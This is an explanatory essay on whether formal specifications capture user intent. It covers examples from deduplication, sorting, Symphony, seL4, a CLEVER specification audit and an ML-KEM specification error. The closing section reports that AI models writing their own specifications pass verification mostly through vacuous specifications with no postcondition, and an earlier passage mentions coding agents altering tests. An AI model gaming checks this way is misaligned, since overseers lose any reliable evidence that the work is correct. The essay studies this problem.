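# Do formal specifications capture what users want, or only move the problem?

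## Intent, specifications, code and proofs

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Tools can run the program and look for violations, or try to prove mathematically that no violation is possible. Computer scientists have worked on such methods since the 1960s. For nearly as long, critics have objected that somebody has to write the specification, and that saying exactly what one wants may be no easier than programming it.

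AI systems that write code have strengthened the objection. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what the program does. Intent here covers everything the user wants from the program, including things the user never stated. Lahiri argues that AI widens the gap because models write code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests even when it is wrong.

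### One request, two programs

Lahiri's example is a request that sounds trivial: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. For the list [1,2,3,2,4] there are two sensible answers. One keeps a single copy of every number and gives [1,2,3,4]. The other throws out every number that occurs more than once and gives [1,3,4]. A language model typically responds with something like this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
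    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The function returns [1,2,3,4]. It raises no error, and a user who wanted [1,3,4] could easily miss the difference. A postcondition settles which reading the user had in mind. It is a condition that a function's output must satisfy whenever its input was allowed, and for the [1,3,4] reading it takes two lines of Python:

```python
assert all(items.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
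assert all(x in result for x in items if items.count(x) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. Here is how some candidate outputs fare.

| Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4] | fails (2 occurs twice in the input) | holds |
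| [1,3] | holds | fails (4 is missing) |
| [1,3,4] | holds | holds |
| [4,3,1] | holds | holds |
| [1,1,3,4] | holds | holds |

The postcondition rules out the wrong reading, but it leaves the order of the output open, which the user may or may not mind. It also allows [1,1,3,4], which hardly anyone who asked for duplicates to be removed would accept. This makes it a partial specification, which fixes some required properties and leaves others open, whether or not its writer meant to.

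This kind of ambiguity also occurs in ordinary work. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, studied Ansible, a language for administering remote computers from a controlling machine. In Ansible, "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" can mean duplicating the file on the remote computer, sending it there from the controller, or fetching it back to the controller. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they prompted wrote code only for the second.

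### Specifications as sets of programs

A specification can be thought of as the set of all programs that meet it, an idea that Councilman and colleagues make precise. Let U be the set of programs the user would be happy with, and S the set the specification permits. U usually has many members, since there are many ways to do the same job and some differences don't matter. For example, someone who wants a program to download a code repository with the tool git won't care if the program first installs git on a machine that already has it. A program is correct, in the sense the user cares about, exactly when it belongs to U. A tool can test whether a program belongs to S, but not whether it belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's head.

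Councilman and colleagues expect S to be larger than U even when the specification is faithful, because people leave things out when they describe what they want. The programs to worry about are then those in S but outside U, such as a function that returns [1,1,3,4], because they pass every check and are still wrong.

Adding requirements to a specification shrinks the set of programs it permits. The newsletter essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* calls the narrower specification a refinement of the original. In its example, a businessperson asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres, which could be a command-line script, a phone app or many other things. Adding "It should be a textbox on a website" rules out most of these but leaves open whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. According to the essay, one can stop refining when any good-faith implementation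 would satisfy the person asking, which may happen long before only one program remains.

Many different programs can satisfy the same specification. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) announced whenwords, a small software library that turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago" and ships with a prose description and tests but no code. From the description and tests, its creator obtained working versions in Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and one made of Excel formulas.

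A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, so that S contains all of U, and complete if it rejects every incorrect behaviour, so that S contains nothing outside U. The two sets coincide only when both hold. (Logicians use the same words differently, for properties of proof systems.) Both properties depend on what the user wants. The two-line postcondition is sound but incomplete for someone who wants [1,3,4] in any order, because it accepts outputs with repeats, but it is unsound for someone who wants [1,2,3,4], because it rejects that answer.

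### From tests to domain-specific languages

Lahiri arranges specifications along a range, according to how much of the program's behaviour they pin down.

Tests are the lightest kind of specification, and each one pairs an input with the output it should give. "For [1,2,3,2,4], return [1,3,4]" is a weak specification, since a function that returns [1,3,4] for every input will pass. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives a less contrived example, in which the only requirement on a function Max is that it return 3 for the list [1,3,2]. A function that returns the largest distance from zero passes, but it returns 5 for [-5,2], which doesn't contain 5. Adding tests rules out more wrong functions, but not all of them. Still, tests have the great merit of being readable, and they have become more important as AI writes more of the code. Fowler (2026), in *Tests as data*, presents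 Matteo Vaccari's argument that developers have become the customers of their coding tools, so customer tests are now the main contract between the two. Vaccari would keep that contract in data files because coding agents can more easily alter it unexpectedly when it is in the test code.

Runtime contracts, such as the two `assert` lines above, come next. They are general conditions on inputs and outputs, written in the same language as the program, and the computer checks them while the program runs. Any mainstream language supports them.

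Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny and Verus, go further because they can state conditions over infinitely many cases. For instance, a contract can say that for every non-empty finite set of numbers, Max returns a member of the set and no member is larger. A running program can't check every possible set, so a verifier translates the code and the contract into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input that would break the contract. If the solver shows that none exists, the contract holds for every allowed input. Often the solver can't complete the proof until the programmer supplies intermediate facts, such as what remains true after each pass through a loop.

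Domain-specific languages, which are small notations for one kind of task, are at the far end. Their specifications are complete enough for a compiler to generate the code. Lahiri's example is 3D, a language for describing the layout of binary data such as network messages. A compiler turns a 3D description into a parser in C or Rust, with a guarantee that the parser matches the description, but a person still has to get the description right.

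Computer Things points out that how to state a requirement and how to check it are partly separate choices. A programmer could evaluate the duplicates postcondition on three hand-picked lists, or on thousands of generated ones, which is property-based testing. The programmer could also run the same two lines on every call in production, or restate them for a verifier and try to prove them. These methods differ in how much they establish. A test shows that the code meets the specification on the inputs somebody tried. A runtime check covers whatever inputs arrive, but it slows the program somewhat and reports a violation only as it happens. A proof covers every allowed input, including those nobody thought of.

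A finite proof can cover all of a program's possible runs because it reasons from the program's text. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who insisted that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, illustrated this kind of reasoning with a puzzle in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off an 8-by-8 board. Trying every arrangement would take enormously long, but colouring the squares like a chessboard gives the answer quickly. Each domino covers one white square and one black one, while the missing corners share a colour, so the remaining white and black squares are unequal in number and no arrangement can work. This argument doesn't require checking any individual arrangement, and it holds for every rectangle with sides of even length.

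### Verification and validation

Even if someone correctly proves that the model's one-line function keeps exactly one copy of each number in any list of integers, the user who wanted [1,3,4] still has the wrong program.

Verification checks that the code meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification describes what the user wants. Dijkstra drew much the same distinction in an earlier note, *A position paper on Software Reliability*, which described a specification as a contract, a "logical firewall" between a program's user and its author. A program can fail its user because the code doesn't meet the specification, or because the specification describes a tool that is clumsy or barely adequate to the task. Dijkstra called the first issue correctness and held that mathematics can, in principle, settle it. He called the second pleasantness, meaning whether a tool that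 meets the specification is pleasant to use in its actual surroundings. He thought this question was too vague for scientific treatment, since hardly anyone has a formal description of those surroundings.

Dijkstra declined to say which issue mattered more, and he advised scientists to work on correctness, where they had something to contribute. That division of labour is reasonable, but with it he also conceded much of what sceptics of formal methods say, because the issue he set aside is the one that involves the user's intent.

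Later work has not found a way around this. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for a specification, meaning the only judge of whether it is right. Councilman and colleagues agree and stress that this is inherent in the problem, whatever the system. Their system, Astrogator, has the user read and confirm a formal query in language close to English, then checks Ansible code against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Both figures are for verification against a query that already matches what the user wants.

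### What the dispute is about

The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky stated the sceptical position bluntly in Joel on Software's *Talk at Yale* (2007). To prove mechanically that a program meets a specification, he argued, the specification has to define everything about the program. Whoever writes it must therefore make every decision the programmer would have made, which is just as hard, and all that has happened is that a problem has moved from one place to another. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) presses a similar claim against people who hope to generate software from documents with AI agents. The duplicates example lends the sceptics some support. To close the gaps in the postcondition, one could write:

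```python
assert result == [x for x in items if items.count(x) == 1]
```

This fixes the order and forbids the repeats. But everything to the right of the `==` is already a working program.

Michael Tsai, a programmer, replied to Spolsky in *Verifying Specifications* (2007). He granted that the decisions don't disappear, but argued that abstraction changes the form of the problem, much as some operations on a signal become easier when one works with its frequencies. Even the one-line version above permits more than one program. It rescans the whole list for every number, so a programmer might well replace it with a faster function that counts everything once, then want proof that the two always agree. A specification also doesn't have to define everything, contrary to what Spolsky supposed. One can prove that a program meets the two-line postcondition while leaving the order open, though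 Spolsky is right that the order then stays unproven. Defenders add that a specification is a second description of the task, and if two descriptions disagree, at least one is wrong.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "moved" to make several claims at once. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each is better assessed separately.

The specification for removing duplicates is at least as long as the code, with two lines of postcondition and one line in the function body. An example this small is weak evidence about larger programs, where the code also has to deal with speed, storage and much else that a specification can leave out.

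A specification shorter than the code doesn't necessarily contain fewer mistakes. It could be wrong in most of the places that matter, while one as long as the code could be wrong in few. The duplicates postcondition, for example, was only two lines long and still incomplete.

That hole in the postcondition came to light as soon as someone tried [1,1,3,4] as an output, before anyone had written a program to go with it. A misreading of the request would be much harder to find if it lay behind both the specification and the code, because the two would then agree.

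## Is a precise specification shorter or easier than the code?

In March 2026 Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, tested the sceptical claim on a real document. OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, a service that watches a project-management board and assigns a coding agent to every open task. The specification is a text file, mostly in English, and OpenAI encourages people to have an agent build Symphony from it in any programming language they like. If that worked reliably, a specification would have replaced a much longer program.

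### The Symphony specification

Gonzalez points out that much of the file is effectively code. One passage is a database schema that lists the 14 fields the service stores about each agent session, with their types. Another gives the number of free slots as `max(max_concurrent_agents - running_count, 0)`. A third sets out the start-up routine line by line in pseudocode. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code, or English so structured that it strongly resembles code.

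The file is also long, at one sixth of the size of the Elixir program that OpenAI supplies with it, yet it didn't yield a working program when Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when prompted. Even when the program ran without error messages, the agent it supervised made no progress on a test task, creating an empty git repository. More detail might help, but Gonzalez compares a specification that keeps growing to the map in Jorge Luis Borges's story that was as large as the empire it showed.

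OpenAI's engineers reported more success six weeks later. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) wrote that Codex, the company's own agent, had built the Elixir version of Symphony in one attempt. They then had Codex build it in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and it succeeded every time. They used the five results to find ambiguities in the specification and simplify it.

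Neither report is strong evidence. Gonzalez made one attempt, in a less common language, and doesn't trace the stalled agent to a gap in the specification. Claude may have broken a rule that was there. The engineers tested their own document with their own agent, and don't explain what they counted as success. A document one sixth the length of the code is a considerable saving if it is nearly good enough. Gonzalez's comparison with Borges's map assumes that the missing precision would take up about as much room as the rest of the program, but it might take a few sentences.

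### Dijkstra on ordinary language

Gonzalez draws his explanation from Dijkstra's late-1970s essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Some people hoped that instructing computers in ordinary language would shift work from the user to the machine. Dijkstra replied that changing an interface can easily create more work for both sides, because communicating across it takes work too. He therefore favoured narrow interfaces such as formal notation, whose few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and he called formal symbols a privilege because they let schoolchildren do what once took genius.

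This is a good argument against long specifications in English but not against formal ones, because a logical formula is as formal as a program, and nothing in the essay implies that the formula must be as long as the program. Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. They did take decades to make, but language models now turn loosely worded requests into working programs every day, so the precision missing from the requests must come from somewhere else.

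### When a specification is sufficient

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, answered the same slogan in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. He calls a specification "sufficient" when any reasonable program it permits would do, so it needs no further refining. Whether a specification is sufficient depends on the user. In his miles-to-kilometres example, three different conversion factors turn 100 miles into 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometres. Someone planning a holiday drive would accept any of these, so the specification can leave the factor out, but someone measuring a race course would need another line to specify it.

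It's hard to tell from the resulting program whether a specification is sufficient. Wayne writes that if the businessperson in his example is happy with whatever Claude Code makes, then the request was sufficiently precise. That doesn't follow from his own definition, which covers every reasonable program that the request permits. The businessperson has seen only one, and another model, or the same model next month, could produce a different one.

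Symphony's file is a specification in Wayne's sense, even though parts of it are nearly code. For instance, it leaves open whether the agent needs a human's approval before running a command, and it makes a dashboard optional. Even the exact passages could often be looser. After a failure, the service waits min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), cap) milliseconds before trying again. With the default cap of five minutes, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds each time. An operator who only wants the service to back off when something is broken would be content with "wait longer after each failure, up to a few minutes". But if another system depends on the exact waits, the specification can't be much shorter than the formula, which is also the code.

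Wayne concedes to the sceptics that programmers will still have to write specifications. He says it seems impossible to get nonprogrammers to express what they want in formal languages, and cites Cucumber, a testing tool meant for business people, as a failed attempt.

### Counting the choices

Arithmetic partly determines how short a specification can be. Suppose a user cares about n independent yes-or-no choices, so that knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the others. There are 2^n possible combinations of answers, and the specification has to identify one of them. Only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 texts are shorter than n bits, so in any notation at least one combination needs n bits or more. Large savings are also rare, since fewer than one combination in 500 can be specified in n − 10 bits or fewer.

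This holds for English, Python and Dafny, and to that extent the sceptics are right that the decisions just move. But writing a program also involves choices that the user doesn't care about, such as how to lay out data in memory. If there are m of these, the code must include n + m choices and the specification only n. Spolsky claims that a specification must define everything about the program, which would mean that m is zero.

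For some tasks, m is close to zero. An income tax with seven bands has six thresholds and seven rates, and none of these thirteen numbers can be derived from the others. The law, the specification and the code must all contain them, and the code adds little more than a loop. Retry schedules, shipping charges and eligibility rules are much the same. For such tasks, the specification can't be far shorter than the code unless the user is willing to leave some of the numbers open.

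### Defaults

A specification can take fewer than n bits for the combinations that people usually want if the writer and reader agree beforehand on a default answer to every choice. The writer then mentions only the exceptions. With 1,000 choices and five exceptions, about 43 bits are enough to identify the five, plus up to ten more to give their number. The other 995 answers are part of the convention, which somebody had to work out earlier and which both sides have to know.

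A language model has many such defaults because it has learned from a great many programs what people usually mean. Asked for a miles-to-kilometres converter, it will choose a language, a layout and a conversion factor without further instructions. These defaults supply much of the precision that an English request lacks. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) describes the model as effectively forced to guess the developer's intent, and compares this to how programmers have always used other people's libraries, reading a sparse description and assuming the rest.

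The guess goes wrong when a user wants something unusual, or when two readings are both common. For example, all six models followed the reading of the Ansible request to copy a file that the researchers didn't mean. A few more words, such as "both paths are on the remote computer", would have corrected them. But a user has to know the default to realise that those words are needed. A user who doesn't know it must either spell out everything that matters or inspect the result, and both take some of the effort that the defaults were saving.

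Shared defaults are also less stable than a written convention, because a newer model can interpret the same prompt slightly differently.

### Sorting

The choices in a sorting task look endless, because every possible list has its own correct output. They aren't independent, however, and a short rule settles them all. In Python it takes two lines:

```python
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
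assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

The first line requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next. The second requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same numbers, each as often as in the input.

People often forget the second condition in a specification of sorting, which is that the output must contain the same elements as the input, each repeated the same number of times. Livshits illustrates property-based testing with a sorting test that checks only the order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Two ordinary tests in the same listing, on [1,3,2] and [1,0,-5], would catch that function. They would miss one that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers, because neither list contains a repeat. For the input [3,1,3], both [1,3] and [7,8] satisfy the order condition, but only [1,3,3] satisfies both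 conditions.

With both lines, every list of integers has exactly one correct output. The same two-line specification still permits every sorting algorithm, from a few lines of insertion sort to the elaborate routines in standard libraries.

One could turn the specification into a program by trying every arrangement of the list until one is in order, so in a way the slogan that a detailed specification is code is true here. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and a computer checking a billion per second would need up to 77 years. A useful sorting program adds a fast way to find the answer, which the specification can leave out. This saving doesn't depend on leaving choices open, since the specification fixes the output completely.

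When the items being sorted are records, the specification again leaves choices open. If a company sorts its employees by department, two people in the same department can come out in either order. A user who had already alphabetized the list would probably want to keep that order within each department, and the specification would need a third condition to ensure it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

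Mathematics has far more extreme cases, if we treat the statement to be proved as the specification and the proof as the program. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that wherever the zeta function ζ(s) equals 0, either s is a negative even integer or the real part of s is 1/2. Stating it takes only a few lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 Lean files and about 17 million lines. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with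 Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It was less than 1/200 as long as the original, but Rubinstein found that the theorem statements were identical.

Nobody had to read 17 million lines of proof to trust the result. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers verified the proof.

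The statement is short partly because Mathlib already defines the complex numbers, the zeta function and everything they depend on. Even short statements need care. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the first version did not account for the point s = 1, where the zeta function has no value and Lean fills in a default one. An unlucky default could have made the hypothesis false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

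Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, but the Lean statement doesn't require a proof to show that. Torres notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof.

### Sizes measured on a verified kernel

seL4 is one of the few real systems with a full formal specification. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code follows an abstract specification of what the kernel does. The specification is about 4,900 lines long, a little over half the length of the 8,700-line code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part of the C code at 7,500 lines, which would make the specification about two thirds as long. These ratios are rough because a line of logic and a line of C aren't the same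 unit.

Much of the specification describes the kernel's interface. It has to state how programs encode their requests in binary, how the kernel reports errors, and which numbers must fit into 32 bits. These choices are mostly arbitrary, but every program that runs on the kernel depends on them, so they count towards n.

The abstract specification is shorter than the code where it describes the kernel's internals, such as the scheduler, which decides what runs next. It describes the scheduler in about five lines. The scheduler collects all the threads (running tasks) that are ready, picks any one of them and switches to it, or else switches to the idle thread, which does nothing. A more detailed layer below sets the policy of searching a set of queues in order of priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns. The queues duplicate information that the kernel holds elsewhere, to make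 it quick to find, so Klein and colleagues also had to prove that the two copies always agree. The C code then adds pointers and memory layout.

Part of this saving is suspect, because it comes from leaving out the policy for choosing which thread runs, and users care about that policy. A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would meet the five-line description, but no program would ever run. A proof that the code meets the specification therefore doesn't show that the scheduling is any good.

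Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the sizes of specifications and code in the seL4 kernel. For each function that the kernel offers to programs, they extracted the relevant slices of the specifications and source code and counted lines in a uniform way. They also used the user manual to score each function in COSMIC function points, a standard measure of how much a piece of software does. The sizes of the slices were strongly related to one another, so functions with more code tended to have longer specifications. The sizes were not strongly related to the function points.

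This correlation fits the idea that most of the detail in a kernel has to be specified. It doesn't show that specifications are as long as code, since specifications that were always a tenth of the length would give the same correlation. A result from one kernel also may not hold for other software. A collection of sorting routines would probably show no such relationship, because they would all have much the same two-line specification.

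### A library without code

The timestamp library whenwords, from *All You Need is Specs?*, is closer to everyday programming. It has roughly 500 lines of specification for five functions and launched with 125 tests. Its creator, Drew Breunig, reports that Claude Code needed only one attempt in each language.

The specification runs to about 100 lines per function, which is probably no shorter than the code would be in any one language. The task consists largely of arbitrary rules, such as whether 90 minutes ago counts as one hour ago or two. Breunig's saving comes from reusing one document for Ruby, Rust, Swift and the other languages.

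Reusing a specification across languages and agents makes it harder to fix. A line added to prevent a bug in the Elixir version might break the Ruby version, or the one that a different agent builds. Checking every combination of agent and language quickly becomes unmanageable. Breunig thought this was tolerable for whenwords, but he pointed out that the database SQLite has 51,445 tests and said he wouldn't build on a database that existed only as a specification.

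Two months later, in *the spec driven development triangle*, a write-up of a talk, Breunig (2026) said he had been wrong to picture a one-way process in which specification and tests go in and code comes out. Users had sent in corrections, including some for tests whose expected answer broke a rounding rule in the specification. He now thinks that writing the code forces new decisions, which then have to go back into the specification. OpenAI's engineers similarly used five implementations of Symphony to find ambiguities.

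This exposes a weakness in the counting argument, which depends on users knowing which n choices they care about. They often find out only when a program, or an agent writing one, has to make a choice. A specification written before any code may be short only because its writer hasn't yet noticed the hard cases.

The larger projects that Breunig surveyed avoided this by using test suites from earlier projects as their specifications. Teams used AI agents to rebuild the Bash shell, a Python interpreter and a C compiler, and all of them relied on large existing suites. Even so, all three projects were still incomplete in March 2026. Anthropic's C compiler, which 16 copies of Claude worked on at a cost of $20,000, reached the point of failing only 1% of its tests, but after that every fix broke something else.

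### Length and difficulty

The length of a specification doesn't determine how hard it is to write. Livshits holds that for a chaotic real-world application, a complete formal specification is often both longer and significantly harder to write than the application itself. He gives no measurements, and seL4's specification is shorter than its code, though a kernel is much tidier than most applications. He also says that specifications probably take more thought per line than code, which is plausible. The two lines about sorting are a small example, since people forget the second one.

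In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, Lamport (2015) describes a contrary case, in which the specification was easier to work with than the code. Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, wrote a program to lay out TLA+ formulas neatly. He wanted it to align them as the user had intended, which he considered impossible to specify precisely. He settled for six alignment rules, written in careful English, and implemented them in 850 lines of code. The rules were easy to implement but hard to debug, because their combined effect was hard to predict. He still found the six rules much easier to understand and correct than the code.

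On another occasion he needed a slightly modified version of a standard algorithm for finding the connected parts of a graph. The changes looked simple, but he wrote a formal specification anyway, and getting it right took a full day of checking. He believes that debugging the finished Java program would have been much harder and might not have found every error.

These are one expert's recollections of using his own language, and Lamport is careful about what he concludes from them. He estimates that 95% of the code programmers write is trivial enough to specify adequately in a couple of sentences of prose, and he does not promise that specifications save time. Gonzalez agrees about time, arguing that specifications were never meant to save it and that anyone whose main concern is fast delivery will probably do better to write the code directly.

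## How specifications come out wrong

A sorting specification that leaves out the second condition permits too much. A specification can also permit too little, permit nothing at all, or describe a different task from the one the user had in mind. The kind of fault matters because some faults appear as soon as somebody tries to prove a program correct, while others can stay hidden for years.

### Six specifications of one function

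Suppose a user wants the largest number in a non-empty list. In Python, the earlier contract for Max takes two lines:

```python
assert result in nums
assert all(x <= result for x in nums)
```

The table compares it with five faulty versions by listing the outputs that each permits for three lists.

| Version | Postcondition | [5,3,7] | [7,3,7] | [-9,2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | `result in nums` and `all(x <= result for x in nums)` | 7 | 7 | 2 |
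| Missing | none | anything | anything | anything |
| Too weak | `all(x <= result for x in nums)` | 7 or more | 7 or more | 2 or more |
| Too strong | `result in nums` and `sum(x >= result for x in nums) == 1` | 7 | nothing | 2 |
| Contradictory | `result in nums` and `all(x < result for x in nums)` | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Another reading | `result in nums` and `all(abs(x) <= abs(result) for x in nums)` | 7 | 7 | -9 |

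With no postcondition, a verifier still checks that the program finishes and never reads past the end of the list, but it will report success for a function that always returns 0. The weak version lacks the line that ties the result to the list, so a function that returns the maximum plus one meets it. The strong version requires the maximum to be greater than every other number, which is impossible when two numbers tie for the maximum. The contradictory version has `<` where it should have `<=`, so the result would have to be smaller than itself. The last version is what a user might want for a list of daily price changes, where the biggest move could be a fall. Tests on lists of positive numbers, like the earlier test of Max on [1,3,2], won't distinguish it from the correct version.

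A postcondition that is too strong or contradictory tends to get noticed because the verifier rejects correct programs. One that is missing, too weak or based on a different reading of the requirement can go unnoticed indefinitely. The reverse is true of preconditions, which state what a program may assume about its input. A precondition that is too strong reduces the range of inputs the proof covers, and a contradictory one leaves no inputs at all. If a precondition requires a list to be both non-empty and shorter than one element, every program meets the specification. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning a program can meet it without doing anything the user wanted.

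The same condition can accept wrong results and reject right ones. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for this same task in which the postcondition only requires the result to be at least 0. A function that returns 0 for [5,3,7] meets it. If the list may contain negative numbers, the condition also rejects the right answer for [-5,-2].

### Specifications written by experts

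CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Its creators adapted them from HumanEval, a set of Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021, and wrote a reference specification in Lean for each one. A model has to write its own specification from the English description, without seeing the reference, and then prove that the two are equivalent. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, through the whole benchmark. When a proof of equivalence failed, the agent could attribute the failure to itself, report an error in one of the specifications, or report that both were defensible readings of the English.

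The audit found 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be faulty. The evidence is strong. The list came from Claude's reports, which typically gave a concrete counterexample for each fault, and Sosso and colleagues inspected them. The other two agents, whose reports didn't contribute to the list, between them blamed the reference in 77 of 81 cases (the 80 plus one with a faulty helper function). The CLEVER team then reviewed and accepted every finding.

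In 48 of the 80 specifications, the fault comes from how Lean expresses things. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, is writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". Suppose a specification should require that if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element. With "and", it requires that the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element. No output can make that true for an empty list, so no program can meet the specification.

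Missing brackets account for another 12. Lean reads "A and B implies C" as "(A and B) implies C". An author might mean that the output is as long as the input, and that if i is a position in the list, item i is doubled. Without brackets, the statement is automatically true whenever the output has the wrong length. Other authors made mistakes with subtraction, because 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

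The remaining faults concern meaning and affect 34 problems, two of which have faults of both sorts. Some of these 34 specifications omit a constraint or an edge case, but most (21) get the task itself wrong, for example by confusing the median with the midpoint between the smallest and largest values.

Despite these faults, Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the 81 flawed entries. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries where the fault weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64, which fits the pattern in the table of maximums.

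For 13 further entries, the reference is defensible, but Claude didn't produce an equivalent specification in any run because the English allows another reading. One problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. About half of the differences the audit recorded between defensible readings concern how to handle inputs at the edge of what is allowed, such as an empty list or a negative number.

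According to the audit, the models also wrote much better specifications than the references. Claude wrote a valid one for 159 of the 161 entries, or 98.8%. That is the best result over up to three runs, and in the last run Claude could offer up to four candidates per problem. Its first run scored 91.3%. Claude also judged the validity of its own specifications while comparing them with the references. The audit team inspected its reasoning, but the CLEVER team's review didn't cover these verdicts. By a stricter measure, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of 80 references that had survived the audit. The true share of good specifications is probably somewhere between 81% and 99%.

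HumanEval's reference programs had far fewer faults. Liu, Xia and colleagues, who built EvalPlus, a larger set of tests for HumanEval, reported in 2023 that 18 of the 164 programs (11%) were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. So on nearly the same tasks, about half of the specifications were faulty, compared with about a tenth of the programs.

Part of that difference is due to Lean, but even without the notation errors, 21% of the specifications were wrong. The checking methods may also contribute, since EvalPlus ran the programs on many more inputs but could miss an error that none of them triggered, whereas trying to prove two specifications equivalent can expose a difference on any input. People writing Lean specifications also get less warning of a slip, because they can't simply run a logical statement as they write it, the way programmers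 can run a Python function.

Tests are a lighter kind of specification, and HumanEval's original tests were faulty too. In an experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, 1,519 of 1,640 model-written programs passed the original tests, but only 1,270 passed the EvalPlus tests. So about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests were probably wrong.

### An error in verified cryptography

ML-KEM is a US standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist quantum computers. The company Cryspen develops a Rust implementation in its library libcrux, along with a mathematical specification for proving the code correct. In February 2026 Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported two errors in that specification, though the Rust code was right in both places.

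One error is in how the specification rounds numbers. ML-KEM compresses some numbers y to d bits and later restores them as 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round the result of dividing by N, one adds N/2 before dividing and then drops the fraction. Compression divides by 3329, so the specification correctly adds 1664. Decompression divides by 2^d and should add 2^(d−1), but the specification adds 1664 again. For d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 1664 / 2 = 832 where the standard gives 0. The other error is a missing step in the encryption formula, so the specification adds polynomials in two incompatible representations, which is like adding a sound wave to its own spectrum.

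A proof that the code matched the specification should have failed at both places. But according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module as correct without checking it, although the documentation listed the module as verified. The errors had been there since the first version of the specification, 18 months earlier.

Before the report about ML-KEM, Cryspen had replied to earlier criticism from Symbolic Software by writing that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that it would be very interested to hear of any. The reply doesn't answer the ML-KEM report, but it suggests the defence that the code people actually run is correct in both places. Symbolic Software is not neutral, since it sells security services and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but anyone can check the rounding argument by hand.

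The code was probably right because it had to work. If decompression had turned 0 into 832, the simplest test would have produced garbled messages. The specification had no such test, so its error went unnoticed until somebody read it closely. An attempt to prove that the code met the specification would have tested both if completed, because correct code can't meet a specification that is wrong in this way.

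### Verified programs with almost nothing to prove

A model that writes both the program and the specification can get a proof by writing a specification that requires very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method published by Li and colleagues in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, has it verified and then translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of the accepted samples, nearly 95% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function defined in a specification.

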